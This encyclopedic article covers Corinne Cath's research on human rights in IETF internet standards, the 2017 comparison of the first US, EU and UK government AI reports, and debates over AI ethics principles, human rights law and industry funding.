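# Corinne Cath on National AI Strategies, the "Good Society" and Technology Governance

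## Cath's career and the case of human rights in internet standards

Corinne Cath, who also publishes as Corinne Cath-Speth, is an anthropologist who studies internet governance, meaning how companies, states, technical bodies and civil society make the rules, standards and operating decisions that keep the internet running. (Civil society here means organisations that are neither state nor business, mainly human rights and digital rights groups.) While much social science about power online deals with social media platforms, Cath studies the engineers and companies behind the infrastructure those platforms run on, whose decisions few users see. Cath was also lead author of a widely used comparison of the first US, EU and UK government reports on AI. The internet research is relevant to AI governance because in both fields small technical communities write rules that affect everybody, and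 outsiders who want those rules to serve the public have to find a way to take part.

Cath studied anthropology and international relations at Utrecht, and before the doctorate worked as a policy adviser in the US House of Representatives and as a programme officer at ARTICLE 19, a London-based freedom of expression organisation. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Corinne Cath-Speth* page lists a master's degree there from 2014 to 2015 and the doctorate from 2016 to 2021, with a studentship from the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science. Cath joined the Open Technology Fund, a US grantmaker that supports open-source technology, in 2022, according to the fund's *Vice President of Research* page. Cath then took a postdoctoral post at TU Delft, working with the computer scientist Seda Gürses and turning to the politics of cloud computing. Cath has since returned to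 ARTICLE 19 to lead its digital team. The author's note to Cath's book chapter *Send Conservatively, Accept Liberally* (May 2026) gives Cath's job title as Interim Director of Digital, while the IETF's *Corinne Cath* page had "head of digital" in July.

### Protocols, the IETF and RFCs

Machines from different makers can exchange data only if they follow the same agreed technical rules, called protocols or standards. The internet's basic protocols break a message into small units called packets, send each one across the network separately and reassemble them at the other end. Protocols that run on top of these include HTTP, which fetches web pages, and TLS, which encrypts what passes between a browser and a website.

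The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), founded in 1986, writes many of these rules. The Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy at Cambridge describes it as a private, industry-led body with open procedures and a rough working culture. Anyone may join its mailing lists. Engineers from Google, Apple, Huawei and other companies do much of the work, and they hum for or against a proposal instead of voting. The IETF's unofficial motto is "rough consensus and running code".

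The IETF publishes its standards in a numbered series called Requests for Comments, or RFCs. The series also includes other material, such as papers from the IETF's research arm, the Internet Research Task Force. Those papers can inform a standard but are not candidates to become one.

### The road to RFC 8280

In October 2014 two human rights advocates came to the IETF with a plan to find out how protocols affect human rights and to write guidelines that engineers could use to limit the harm. Cath's 2020 paper *The Technology We Choose to Create* describes how three people set up a Human Rights Protocol Considerations group inside the IETF's research arm: a lawyer who ran a digital rights organisation in Brazil, a technologist at a freedom of expression organisation in the UK, and an American engineer with long experience of the IETF. About 75 people were active in the group between 2014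 and 2017, roughly a third each from industry, advocacy organisations and universities. Up to 120 people came to the meetings. In March 2017 one of the chairs spoke on human rights to a plenary of the whole IETF.

Cath wrote a master's dissertation on the group and then a paper with the philosopher Luciano Floridi, also at Oxford. Cath and Floridi (2016) drew on 30 interviews and more than 200 documents for *The Design of the Internet's Architecture by the Internet Engineering Task Force*. They argued that the work of standards bodies is inherently political, so the IETF has a moral obligation to make its work consistent with human rights. They said it should meet this obligation through a standing practice they called "responsibility-by-design".

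Cath and Floridi acknowledged the difficulties. The IETF was unelected and had no authority to interpret human rights law. States interpret the same rights differently, while a protocol needs one narrow definition that works everywhere. If engineers did build particular rights into the network, a large country such as China might abandon the common standards and split the internet. Yet the IETF had already made decisions that affected rights, and Cath and Floridi thought that doing nothing would tacitly accept uses of the internet that made it less open. The dilemma is real, but their paper is more convincing on the first thesis than on the other two, because showing that a design has political effects does not settle who should be responsible for them.

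RFC 8280, *Research into Human Rights Protocol Considerations* (ten Oever and Cath, 2017), appeared in October 2017, three years after the proposal. It was more cautious than the paper with Floridi. It reviewed a dispute between researchers who want universal rights "baked into" the architecture and researchers who think rigid designs break and that engineers should leave room for different outcomes in different places. The research group took neither side. Cath and Niels ten Oever, who was then at ARTICLE 19, wrote that it was too early to say whether hard-coding rights into protocols was wise or even feasible. They asked engineers to make such choices consciously and write them down.

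### How a right becomes a question

The researchers read RFCs and mailing lists, searched them with a text-analysis program, sat in on working groups and held over 30 interviews at an IETF meeting in Dallas in March 2015. They then listed protocols relevant to free expression and association, identified recurring technical concepts, agreed a definition for each and matched the concepts to rights. Engineers who would not know how to apply a right such as freedom of assembly could work with these concepts. In their mapping, freedom of assembly and association depends on connectivity, decentralisation, censorship resistance, anonymity, pseudonymity and security.

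Each concept then got its own questions. A few of them, shortened:

| Concept | What the designer should ask | Rights affected |
|---|---|---|
| Connectivity | Does the protocol put functions in the middle of the network that the end machines could perform? | Expression; assembly and association |
| Privacy | Could it affect the confidentiality of metadata? Could it counter traffic analysis? | Expression; non-discrimination |
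| Content agnosticism | Does it favour some content or services over others in routing? | Expression; non-discrimination; equal protection |
| Internationalisation | Do people have to read or type text in it, and can they do so in any script? | Expression; political participation; cultural life |

Ten Oever and Cath use Internet Protocol version 4 (IPv4) as an example of how a protocol's design can affect human rights. Every IPv4 packet starts with a header that contains, at fixed positions, the addresses of the sending and receiving machines. The network needs the destination address to deliver the packet. But because both addresses are visible, whoever runs the equipment along the way can also see which machines are communicating, and can block packets between one pair while letting everything else through. Encrypting the message does not prevent this, since the header stays readable. A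 provider ordered to cut off a newspaper's website can do so without reading any of its content. Ten Oever and Cath call this kind of blocking one of the most common limits on people's ability to communicate, and they treat it as a restriction on assembly as well as on expression.

The designers could have done otherwise, to a degree. The RFC points to research designs that hide the sender from the network, and to Tor, a system for anonymous connections whose developers had to work against the design of IPv4. Ten Oever and Cath add that a harmful feature does not make a protocol bad or its designers evil. The questionnaire does not recommend any particular practice, so an engineer could answer every question, conclude that the addresses have to stay visible, and still have followed the guidance.

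Another of their cases was a small success. When a web server cannot deliver a page, it returns a numbered code, such as 404 for "not found". Some participants wanted a new code, 451, for pages that are unavailable for legal reasons; the number alludes to Ray Bradbury's novel about book burning. At the Dallas meeting, critics dismissed it as "political theatre" with no obvious use for a machine. Supporters answered that organisations crawling the web could count such codes to measure censorship. The IETF's steering group approved 451 in December 2015, and according to the RFC, its usefulness to civil society played a substantial part in the decision. The code has a modest reach because it mostly marks pages that companies remove openly in response to legal requests. Much filtering happens lower down in the network, where nobody sends a 451, and a government that censors in secret has no reason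 to use it.

In September 2024, Grover and ten Oever published an update to the guidelines as RFC 9620, *Guidelines for Human Rights Protocol and Architecture Considerations*. They revised the questionnaire and described five ways to review a draft: work through the questions, read closely for likely effects, interview experts, interview the people affected, and trace what happens after the protocol is deployed. They advise reviewers to start early, because a review at the last call for comments seldom changes much. They acknowledge that some exposed signals, such as IP addresses, are difficult to remove. Like its predecessor, RFC 9620 is not a standard, and engineers are not required to use it.

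Cath's 2020 paper reports "limited success" in getting IETF engineers to adopt RFC 8280 or its account of protocols and rights. By July 2026, four other RFCs had cited it, according to the IETF's listing. That count doesn't suggest wide adoption, although engineers may use a checklist without citing it.

### Why the engineers resisted

Cath tried to explain this reception in a doctoral thesis, *Changing Minds and Machines* (Cath-Speth, 2021), which examines what part the IETF's culture plays in the politics of its work. It draws on 65 interviews, archives and three years of fieldwork between 2017 and 2020. By then Cath was a named author of RFC 8280 and was also studying the people who were ignoring it. Cath acknowledges this in the 2020 paper, describing the author's role as that of a "penholder", who records a discussion more than drives it. Cath says that keeping this role gave close access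 to the debate without an obligation to argue its content.

Cath's explanation starts with how engineers understand protocols, which they discuss in terms of connectivity, interoperability, openness and "permissionless innovation", the freedom to build something new on the network without asking anyone. Cath finds a shared belief behind these ideas, that protocols do not prescribe use. Adoption is voluntary, and people decide what to do with the technology. To engineers who believe this, a human rights requirement looks like an attempt to dictate outcomes, and therefore like bad engineering. Advocates also faced a narrow idea of evidence. They struggled to make the case for values that nobody could measure or observe in the network, and participants called Cath's interview-based research "anecdotal".

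RFC 8280 itself lends the engineers' view some support. It lists permissionless innovation, connectivity and interoperability among the features that help people exercise their rights, so the engineers could fairly say that they were already defending human rights by leaving the network open and its users alone. The two camps disagreed about whether that was enough.

Cath argues that IETF engineers disclaim politics but intervene selectively in matters of public interest, when their own commitments are under threat. Cath's term for this in the thesis is "engineered innocence". In a 2021 interview with Response-ability.tech, a podcast on technology and social science, Cath said the engineers worry more about surveillance by governments than by companies, and more about privacy than about discrimination, though human rights law covers both. The IETF's record supports at least part of this account.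 It has published an RFC titled "Pervasive Monitoring Is an Attack", and its 2004 mission statement says that neither the internet nor the IETF is value-neutral.

Many engineers told Cath that they call their work neutral in public because they fear that any other language would invite regulation. Others sincerely take "politics" to mean government interference, which Cath grants has sometimes produced poor technology. An advocate and an engineer can therefore argue about the politics of a protocol while meaning different things by the word.

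The rest of the explanation concerns manners. Hackcurio's *What's Wrong with Loud Men Talking Loudly?*, a short essay Cath wrote in 2020 to accompany a video of an IETF discussion, says the IETF has a reputation for running on loud men talking loudly. The IETF's own guide warns newcomers that participants can be "surprisingly direct, sometimes verging on rude". Some veterans say the roughness gets the job done, but Cath thinks it determines who stays. *The Enemy is us*, Cath's slides for a 2021 talk to network operators, lists what appear to be the shares of women in the IETF (about 10%), US cybersecurity (24%), and science and technology in the Netherlands (27%). One interviewee quoted in the slides was tired of being "mistaken for someone's wife or shouted down" when raising a valid question.

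Cath describes the underlying mistake as confusing "procedural openness" with "cultural accessibility". Because no rule keeps anyone out, insiders conclude that nobody is excluded. Cath acknowledges sincere attempts at reform but finds them too weak, because they address harm after it happens and leave the habits that cause it in place. Cath says the IETF must give up some of its most valued working habits, which goes further than a general appeal to be nicer.

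Taking part in standards-setting carries its own risk for human rights advocates. To be heard, they learn to speak as the engineers do, and Cath warned in the podcast interview that they may end up scaling back their aims to fit.

The 2026 chapter, published in *The Politics of Open Infrastructures*, a collection edited by Mayer, Mager and Ridgway (2026), applies the argument to current regulation. Its title, already used for a thesis chapter, plays on an old engineering maxim about being strict in what one sends and tolerant in what one accepts. Cath argues that confrontational habits and optimistic stories about technology systematically disadvantage women and non-commercial participants, and that this matters more as the EU hands more of its regulatory aims to standards bodies. Under the AI Act, for example, companies can show that they comply with many requirements by following European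 technical standards, so people who find the standards committees unbearable lose a say in the details of the law.

### The objection from Mueller and Badiei

Some scholars of internet governance doubt that the advocates should have been at the IETF in the first place. In *Requiem for a Dream*, Mueller and Badiei (2019) argue that human rights are mainly a political and institutional achievement, secured by courts, laws and organised pressure. They think the claim that engineers can secure rights through architecture oversimplifies how technology and society interact. The paper includes two short case studies of standards work that touched on rights, which Mueller and Badiei read as evidence against some of the claims made for protocols. In *The Would-Be Technocracy*, Badiei and Fidler similarly criticise "design determinism". They argue that a protocol has no effect on rights by itself,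 so assessing its impact requires studying the setting in which people use it.

The IPv4 example can support either side. Visible addresses make blocking easy, but a government gives the order and a provider carries it out, and the same header does far less harm in a country with independent courts. Mueller and Badiei would put the effort into the courts. A defender of RFC 8280 would reply that ease matters because a government will block more when blocking is easy.

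The two sides are closer on some points than they seem. Ten Oever and Cath wrote in 2017 that nobody can deduce a protocol's impact from its design alone, and that technology can never be fully equated with a human right. One of the thesis's epigraphs, from the technology lawyer Sean McDonald, compares using technology to fix technology's harms with using gun design to stop gun violence, which is worth doing but is not a solution. The objection applies more strongly to Cath and Floridi's paper, since they did want the IETF to enable human rights through its standards. Ten Oever has since written a report on how the internet's governing institutions widened the gap between the internet's public promise and the reality, which brings him closer to Mueller and Badiei.

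In the thesis, Cath replies that such critics dismiss human rights work at the IETF without analysing the culture in which it takes place. This is a fair point about method. If advocates failed because engineers would not listen, their failure is weak evidence about whether protocols matter. However, the reply does not answer the main objection. Cath explains why the engineers resisted, but a study of attitudes and working habits cannot establish whether rights would be safer had they agreed.

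The evidence is also limited because it comes mostly from one organisation and one researcher, who had worked for ARTICLE 19 and co-written the document whose reception was at issue. Cath and Floridi had listed interviewee and researcher bias among the weaknesses of their earlier study, and had tried to correct for it by checking interviews against documents and observation. But in ethnography, a researcher's involvement is also a source of knowledge. After Cath told a meeting of network operators in 2016 that they should consider the social effects of their decisions, a man in the audience remarked, "young female anthropologist pushes all the wrong buttons". Cath took the remark as evidence of norms that nobody in the community would have stated if asked, and a survey would probably have missed it.

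The thesis cannot rule out more ordinary explanations. RFC 8280 is about eighty pages long and optional, and following it means extra work for busy people with no commercial return. By Cath's account, the engineers do care about privacy, and protocol designers had privacy guidance even before RFC 8280. Yet according to both human rights RFCs, privacy reviews are neither standardised nor implemented. A general dislike of additional checklists would explain that at least as well as engineered innocence does.

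Applying the findings to AI standards requires accounting for different rules on participation. Anybody can take part in the IETF as an individual, so Cath could separate its open procedure from its closed culture. The European bodies that write standards for the AI Act work largely through national standards organisations, so an advocate there may face a formal barrier before any cultural one.

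## The first US, EU and UK government reports on AI

In 2016, the White House, a committee of the European Parliament and a committee of the UK House of Commons each published a report on how to prepare society for AI. *Artificial Intelligence and the ‘Good Society’*, published online in 2017 and in print in 2018, compares the three reports. Cath wrote the paper with Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt, Mariarosaria Taddeo and Luciano Floridi, and all five belonged to both the Oxford Internet Institute and the Alan Turing Institute.

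Cath and her co-authors asked how each report treats the development of a "good AI society", their term for a society that has decided what it wants AI to contribute and steers AI towards it. They also asked what role each report's drafters give to government, companies and researchers, and where the recommendations need improvement. They closely read the first round of reports and two companion documents to the US report, but left out the official replies.

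The US and UK reports date from October 2016, and the European one is a draft dated 31 May 2016. The body of the paper also gives the May date, but the abstract dates all three reports to October 2016.

The US report came from the executive branch, which could act on it. The European document was a committee's draft motion asking the European Commission to propose a law, and the UK document was advice from a group of MPs to the government, which usually has 60 days to reply.

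### The US report: innovation first

White House officials held five public workshops and received 161 responses to a call for comments before publishing the National Science and Technology Council's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016). In Cath and colleagues' summary, the report's reasoning is that AI is good for innovation and growth, which are good for society, so the government should fund research, set outer limits and otherwise stay out of the way.

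The officials advised regulators to start by weighing the risks that AI removes from a product against the risks it adds. If existing rules already cover the product, as they do for cars and aircraft, the agency should then ask whether those rules are adequate or need adapting. If new requirements would raise costs or slow useful inventions, it should look for lighter ones that still protect safety and fair competition. Most people who answered the call for comments also thought broad regulation of AI was inadvisable at that time.

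Cath and colleagues praised the White House report for its public consultation, its attention to diversity in the AI workforce and its research plan, which had no equivalent in the other two reports. But they thought the White House relied too much on industry, because self-regulation tends to favour companies' goals over everyone else's. They compared fitting AI into existing rules to putting round pegs into square holes. They also wanted the report to do more about autonomous weapons than promise to apply humanitarian law, and more about transparency than propose voluntary standards and further research.

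One of their best criticisms is that the White House called for unbiased data sets without naming anyone with the authority to decide what counts as unbiased. Police records, for example, may list arrests accurately and still reflect where officers chose to patrol, so deciding whether they are fit for training a system is partly a political question.

The complaint about old rules is less persuasive. Aviation regulators know a lot about aircraft safety, so it makes sense to start from their rules when a drone uses AI. This approach fails mainly where no regulator is responsible for the product, or where one system is used for hundreds of purposes.

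### The European draft: robots and liability

The European Parliament's *Recommendations to the Commission on Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2016), drafted by the MEP Mady Delvaux, dealt mainly with physical robots. Its proposed definition of a "smart autonomous robot" required a physical support, which would exclude a program that screens loan applications. Cath and colleagues saw this focus as the main difference from the other two reports.

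The draft dealt mainly with liability. Under the EU's product liability law at the time, an injured person had to prove the damage, a defect in the product and a causal link between them. A robot that learns from experience might hurt somebody without any manufacturing defect. Delvaux therefore proposed strict liability, under which the injured person would only have to prove the damage and that the robot's behaviour caused it. Producers would have to insure their robots, much as motorists insure cars, and a fund would pay where there was no insurance. The draft also asked the Commission to explore treating the most sophisticated robots as "electronic persons" with obligations, including making good any damage they cause.

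A new European agency for robotics and AI would monitor the technology, advise public authorities and keep a register of advanced robots. A charter would set out a voluntary code for engineers, a code for research ethics committees, and model licences for designers and users.

Cath and colleagues liked the combination of binding law and voluntary codes, and approved of having public authorities rather than industry set the long-term direction. They objected that the charter would not be binding, that the committee had not explained what rules should govern robot tests on real streets, and that the guiding ethical principles left out accountability and transparency.

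This last criticism is only partly right. The draft's main list of principles omits accountability and transparency, and Cath and colleagues acknowledged that the licence for designers provides for transparency. But the annexed code for engineers has a heading on accountability and a provision that engineers should guarantee transparency, and the code for ethics committees also covers both. A fairer criticism would have been that the committee put them only in the voluntary part.

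### The UK report: a standing commission

The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee began the inquiry that led to *Robotics and artificial intelligence* (2016) after the government failed to produce a short statement of the evidence for its AI policy. The committee concluded that it was too soon for sector-wide regulation but that scrutiny of AI's ethical, legal and social effects had to begin at once. It called for a standing Commission on Artificial Intelligence, based at the Alan Turing Institute, to provide this scrutiny. The commission would establish principles, advise the government on any regulation needed and encourage public debate. Its members would come from computing, law, philosophy and the social sciences, and from industry, NGOs and the public.

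In the evidence, research institutes at Oxford and Cambridge had recommended a body like the one Mary Warnock led on the ethics of IVF in the 1980s, and the innovation foundation Nesta had argued for a "Machine Intelligence Commission".

Cath and colleagues called the commission an excellent suggestion and noted that neither of the other reports had anything like it. They would have merged it with a planned council on data ethics, because biased data can make an algorithm unfair and an algorithm can produce biased data. They also welcomed the MPs' reference to the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, as protection against automated decisions. They were less happy with the light-touch approach to regulation, the unstated free-market assumptions and the lack of a plan for carrying out the recommendations.

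All five authors were affiliated with the institute that would have hosted the commission they were praising. A footnote there contains the start of a disclosure, but the text is garbled and ends at the institute's initials. Their argument for the commission may still be sound, but readers should know about their interest in it.

The authors also observed that the committee seemed to have visited only one AI company, Google DeepMind, which gave an impression of preference. The committee's annex describes only that visit, which three members made in June 2016. But the visit is weak evidence of favouritism, because the MPs also received 67 written submissions and heard 12 witnesses, including people from Microsoft, the robot maker ABB and Article 36, a group concerned about autonomous weapons.

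### The missing vision

| | US | EU | UK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who leads | Government with private industry | European Commission and a new agency | Government and a standing commission |
| Guiding values | Public good, fairness, safety | "European and humanistic values", including dignity | "Socially beneficial" AI |
| Main instruments | Research funding and existing regulation | Liability law, an agency, a voluntary charter | Expert advice and public debate |
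| What Cath and colleagues found missing | Methods for transparency; a stronger role for government | AI without a body; transparency and accountability as leading principles | A plan for carrying out the recommendations |

Cath and colleagues concluded that each report deals adequately with many ethical, social and economic issues, but none offers a long-term political vision, meaning an account of how responsibility, cooperation and values fit together in the kind of society people want to build. They asked for "a social strategy for AI, not mere tactics".

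Cath and her co-authors based their case for urgency on Floridi's idea of "mature information societies", in which people take digital technology for granted in everything they do. As a society matures, people rely more on AI while noticing it less. Cath and her co-authors argued that if governments wait, companies will already have decided in practice what a good AI society is, without having to answer to the public.

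The same worry prompted their warning about ethics training, which applied to all three reports. Teaching engineers and the public about ethics is useful, but it can also let a government pass its own responsibility to firms and citizens. An engineer trained in ethics may recognise that a product is harmful and still be legally overruled by a manager. The White House officials had acknowledged that ethics training was not enough and wanted to add technical tools for preventing bad outcomes. That only partly meets the objection, because it is developers who would use the tools.

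The overall verdict is harder to defend because it judges two parliamentary committees by something they were in no position to deliver. Cath and colleagues partly concede this, writing that a comprehensive vision may not have been the aim of any of the reports. They also explain in a footnote that the European committee concentrated on civil liability because the EU had the power to regulate it. The UK government's position was already public when they submitted the paper. The UK Parliament's *Robotics and artificial intelligence inquiry* page dates the official response to 16 January 2017, and the journal received the manuscript on 20 January. Leaving out the response kept the comparison tidy, but it is a more natural place than a committee report to look for the government's strategy.

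The comparison also omits a disagreement about how capable AI might become. The White House officials thought it very unlikely that machines would match humans' general intelligence within 20 years. The European draft raised the possibility that AI could surpass human intellect within a few decades and threaten humanity's control over its own future. A government would need a rather different long-term vision depending on which view it accepted.

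### A council and human dignity

Cath and colleagues proposed a process for working out what the good AI society would be, and a principle to guide it, rather than trying to describe that society themselves.

The process centred on an international Council on AI and Data Ethics, in which governments, companies, civil society and researchers would take part as equals. Governments would set it up, because they have a democratic mandate and voters can hold them to account, but the council would then be independent. It would first describe the future that people would like AI to help bring about, and only then give ethical advice on particular innovations.

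The authors want governments to take the lead because they are accountable, but they also want the council to be independent of governments. These aims are in tension, because nobody would have elected the council, yet its members would define the good society for everyone else. The council would only give advice, so it could not impose its view or stop a company or government from ignoring it.

They cited internet standards bodies as evidence that such an arrangement can work. Cath's later findings on exclusion at the IETF weaken the example. The tasks also differ, because a council could not test whether it had described the right society in the way engineers can test whether two machines exchange data correctly.

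The authors proposed human dignity as the guiding principle. They acknowledged the main objection, that many people have called dignity an empty concept and that it means different things to different groups. They answered by tying it to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights and the GDPR, which they thought implicitly assumed it. The dangers they named included people adapting themselves to inflexible machines and being profiled into categories they cannot escape.

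The answer shows that dignity has an established place in law, but not that the concept can settle hard cases. The European draft warned that replacing people with robots could dehumanise care. But in the UK inquiry, a college for disabled young people complained that university laboratories were not building the assistive robots that people needed at home, and a group of 61 primary school children made helping disabled people "move and walk" their top priority for robots. Somebody who can get out of bed without waiting for a carer may well experience the robot as a gain in dignity, so both sides can appeal to the principle.

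### What the governments did next

The European Parliament adopted a modified version of the robotics draft in February 2017, by 451 votes to 138 with 20 abstentions (European Parliament, summary of *Civil law rules on robotics*, 2017). *Achieving a 'Good AI Society'* (Roberts, Cowls and colleagues, 2021) compared the EU and the US again. Taddeo and Floridi co-wrote it, but Cath did not, so it was more a follow-up from the same research circle than an independent test.

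Roberts and colleagues accepted that many visions of a good AI society can be valid, provided they rest on values such as democracy, justice, privacy and human rights. They treated dignity as one of several European values, no longer as the organising idea. They found that the EU had filled most of the gaps identified in 2017. It had begun to treat AI separately from robotics, and a group of 52 experts had included transparency and accountability among seven requirements for trustworthy AI. The Commission had also drafted the AI Act, which sorted systems into four levels of risk, banned those at the highest level and imposed duties on the makers of high-risk systems.

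The US had stayed closer to its 2016 position. The Trump administration at first declined to write a national plan, then launched the American AI Initiative in 2019 and told agencies to avoid regulatory overreach. Roberts and colleagues judged the EU's domestic approach "ethically superior" and thought the US had left companies too free to put their own interests before citizens'. They also criticised the EU for investing too little, having no developed position on military AI, and drafting a law that would let most providers of high-risk systems check their own compliance. They were partly comparing a European bill with American practice, which favours the EU because the difficulties of enforcing a bill have not yet appeared.

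The UK never adopted a general AI law in this period. Roberts, Babuta and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence regulation in the United Kingdom*, describe how the government decided in 2018 to leave AI to existing regulators, each in its own field. A White Paper in March 2023 kept that approach and added five principles without legal force. The MPs had wanted a commission at a research institute, but the government set up bodies within government, such as the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation. Roberts, Babuta and colleagues thought regulators could tailor rules well to their own sectors, but saw a particular risk with general-purpose systems that affect many sectors.

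By 2025 the differences were sharper, and all three governments were putting more weight on growth:

- **US:** A presidential order of January 2025 made American dominance in AI the stated policy. The White House's AI Action Plan followed in July, with sections on faster innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security.
- **EU:** The AI Act became law in 2024, and its bans on certain uses took effect in February 2025. That November the Commission proposed delaying the rules for high-risk systems. On liability, the main subject of the 2016 draft, the EU extended its product liability law to software in 2024, but the Commission announced in 2025 that it would drop a separate proposal on AI liability.
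- **UK:** The AI Opportunities Action Plan of January 2025 concentrated on computing capacity, skills and the use of AI in the economy and public services. It relied on existing regulators and did not propose a general AI law.

The American plan poses a problem for the 2017 argument. It has the explicit national purpose that Cath and colleagues found missing in 2016, but that purpose is to win a race. They mostly criticized the lack of a vision, though the content of the vision may matter more. They appealed to dignity to supply that content, but a government that prefers another goal can disregard it.

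No existing body matches the council they proposed, though two come close. The Global Partnership on AI, which the US and the EU joined in 2020, brings governments together with outside experts. According to Roberts and colleagues, the US at first stayed out because it feared the partnership's focus on ethics would hold back innovation, and joined mainly to counter China. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the General Assembly established in August 2025, has the independence that Cath and colleagues wanted. Its 40 members serve in a personal capacity. But their job is to assess the evidence on AI's opportunities, risks and effects, not to prescribe policy. The Assembly created a separate Global Dialogue on AI Governance for governments and others to discuss what to do. Neither the panel nor the dialogue is meant to describe the society that AI should help to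 build, which was to be the council's first job.

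## AI ethics principles and human rights

AI ethics principles are non-binding statements of values, such as fairness or transparency, that companies, governments or expert groups adopt for AI. In *The Promise and Perils of International Human Rights Law for AI Governance* (2022), the legal scholar Anna Su cites a count of 167 by April 2020.

Several pressures produced AI ethics principles. Journalists had reported since about 2013 that machine learning systems trained on biased records reproduce the bias, and *Economies of Virtue* (Phan, Goldenfein et al., 2022) describes how public opinion turned against large technology companies over the same years. Google published its principles in June 2018, after a backlash over its work on Project Maven, a US Defense Department project that used AI to analyse drone imagery. Companies also preferred writing their own rules to waiting for legislation,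 and many officials agreed with them that law adapts slowly and holds back innovation. Governments wrote national strategies partly to gain a say in the values of a technology they thought strategically important.

Critics accuse some companies of "ethics washing", or adopting the appearance of ethical conduct to avoid regulation. But even sincere principles can be vague. Su cites the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, who counted at least 21 definitions of fairness, so a company that promises fair AI can pick a definition its product already meets. Su argues that human rights law leaves less room for this because courts and campaigners have spent decades working out what terms like equality and non-discrimination require.

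### The 2018 theme issue

Cath edited *Governing artificial intelligence* (2018), a theme issue of the Royal Society's journal *Philosophical Transactions A*, with Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi, who also co-wrote the comparison of government reports. Its eight articles covered ethics, ways of explaining algorithmic decisions, and auditing. They came out of three workshops that the editors held in 2017 and 2018.

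Among the contributors, Pagallo wrote about the legal status of robots, and Veale, Binns and Edwards considered whether a trained model can legally count as personal data. Winfield and Jirotka wrote about putting ethical principles into practice in robotics, while Harambam, Helberger and Van Hoboken discussed giving readers more control over news recommendations. Floridi wrote about "soft ethics". Kroll argued that algorithms are fundamentally understandable, and that using inadequate technology is malpractice by whoever controls the system. Nemitz wrote about the power of a few corporations over AI. Vidushi Marda wrote about India, where the debate focused on growth and innovation at the expense of social questions.

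In the introduction, Cath asks who sets the agenda for AI governance, what "cultural logic" that agenda carries, and who benefits from it. Cath argues that industry has too large a part in setting the agenda. US senators had asked Facebook's chief executive to suggest regulation for his own company. Of the 52 members of the European Commission's expert group on AI, almost half appeared to come from industry, 17 from universities and only four from civil society. The cultural logic is the idea that AI is too complicated for outsiders to understand, which makes the companies look indispensable to anybody drafting rules. Kroll's article supports Cath's argument by disputing that AI is too complicated for outsiders to understand.

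A headcount is a better measure of access than of influence. The same expert group later based its ethics guidelines on the fundamental rights in the EU treaties and in international law, which would be surprising from a body under industry control. But the guidelines were voluntary, so companies gave up little by agreeing to them. Cath also wrote that AI programming does not necessarily require massive resources and that much of its value comes from data. This part of the argument is dated, because training the leading models now takes enormous amounts of computing power, which strengthens the worry about a handful of companies.

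Cath called the industry's efforts "laudable" and said the introduction was not a dismissal of them, but argued that voluntary ethics and narrow technical definitions of fairness did not go far enough. Cath was also concerned that people might wrongly assume these covered human rights and social justice. Nemitz, Floridi and Marda all wanted human rights principles included. Cath approved of this but did not yet explain how a rights-based approach would work.

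### A facial recognition case

Others were trying to fill that gap at the time. Mark Latonero, a researcher at the institute Data & Society, proposed human rights as a "North Star" for AI in a report also called *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Latonero, 2018). ARTICLE 19's *Governance with teeth* (2019) set out a human rights-based approach to both ethics and technical work on fairness.

In 2020 Cath and Latonero joined Marda, then at ARTICLE 19, and Roya Pakzad, founder of the research organisation Taraaz, to teach a tutorial called "Leap of FATE" (fairness, accountability, transparency and ethics) at a computer science conference in Barcelona. They planned half an hour of talks and an hour of group work on one case, in which researchers at a technology company develop a facial recognition tool and a law enforcement agency uses it (Cath-Speth et al., 2020).

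Suppose the police use a facial recognition tool to compare 100,000 marchers with a watchlist. Half the marchers belong to a group for which the tool gives a false match once in 1,000 scans. For the other half, the rate is one in 200. The police will wrongly flag about 50 people from the first group and 250 from the second.

In a fairness analysis, researchers examine whether error rates differ between groups, why, and how to reduce the gap. They might find that their training images included too few faces from the second group, add more, and bring its error rate down to one in 1,000. The number of false matches would fall from 300 to 100, split evenly between the groups. This is an improvement, but it also lets the police identify people at a political demonstration more reliably, a harm that the fairness test does not measure.

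A human rights analysis starts with the people affected, including all 100,000 marchers and anyone who stayed home because of the cameras. Cath-Speth and colleagues wrote that facial recognition had impeded privacy, non-discrimination, freedom of expression, and freedom of assembly and association during the protests in Hong Kong. The researchers' error rates still matter because they are evidence about non-discrimination, but that is only one of the rights affected.

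The police act for the state, which must respect these rights, justify any restriction of them, and protect people against abuses by companies. The company has its own responsibilities under the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights (2011). It should avoid contributing to harm, and should try to prevent harm directly linked to its products through a business relationship, even if it did not contribute to that harm. The company is therefore not excused because the police chose where to point the cameras. Before selling the tool, it should find out what the customer wants it for, and limit the permitted uses or refuse the sale.

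AI ethics principles and human rights law differ most on remedy. If an officer arrests somebody on a false match, a fairness team can correct the model, but that doesn't help the person arrested. Under human rights law, that person should be able to complain to an independent body and obtain redress. Catriona Gray, a doctoral researcher at the University of Bath, notes in *Critically Embracing Human Rights Frameworks in AI* that effective remedy also includes preventing the harm from happening again. Su mentions a British court ruling that police use of facial recognition had violated human rights and data protection law, although the court did not suspend all use of the technology.

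Cath-Speth and colleagues called human rights "complementary" to FATE work, and did not propose to replace ethics. For example, a lawyer who wants to prove discrimination needs somebody to measure the error rates. Shin (2020), who attended, seems to have heard a sharper contrast, and in *Critiquing and rethinking at ACM FAT 2020* took away the point that human rights have "more currency than ethics" and so offer better accountability.

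The four presenters also wanted approaches based in law that "provide concrete obligations for industry". Their framework falls short of this because the UN Guiding Principles are not legally enforceable. Unless a state passes a law, the company in the example is following another voluntary standard, though one far more specific than a promise to be fair.

### Industry money and its critics

In 2022 Cath returned to the subject with *Your Thoughts for a Penny*, a chapter in *Economies of Virtue* about the people who study AI ethics. Cath wrote it with Os Keyes, a former data scientist who was then a PhD candidate in the United States. The chapter describes their experience of industry money as doctoral researchers.

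Cath joined senior colleagues on projects for large social media companies, on subjects such as AI content moderation, and gained a rare view of how these companies make decisions. But when Cath suggested discussing their business model, which depends on collecting personal data, the senior researchers usually objected before any company could. When Cath asked whether the grants forbade it, they always said, in some form, that the money came with "no strings attached" but that they were not going to tell the company to change its business model.

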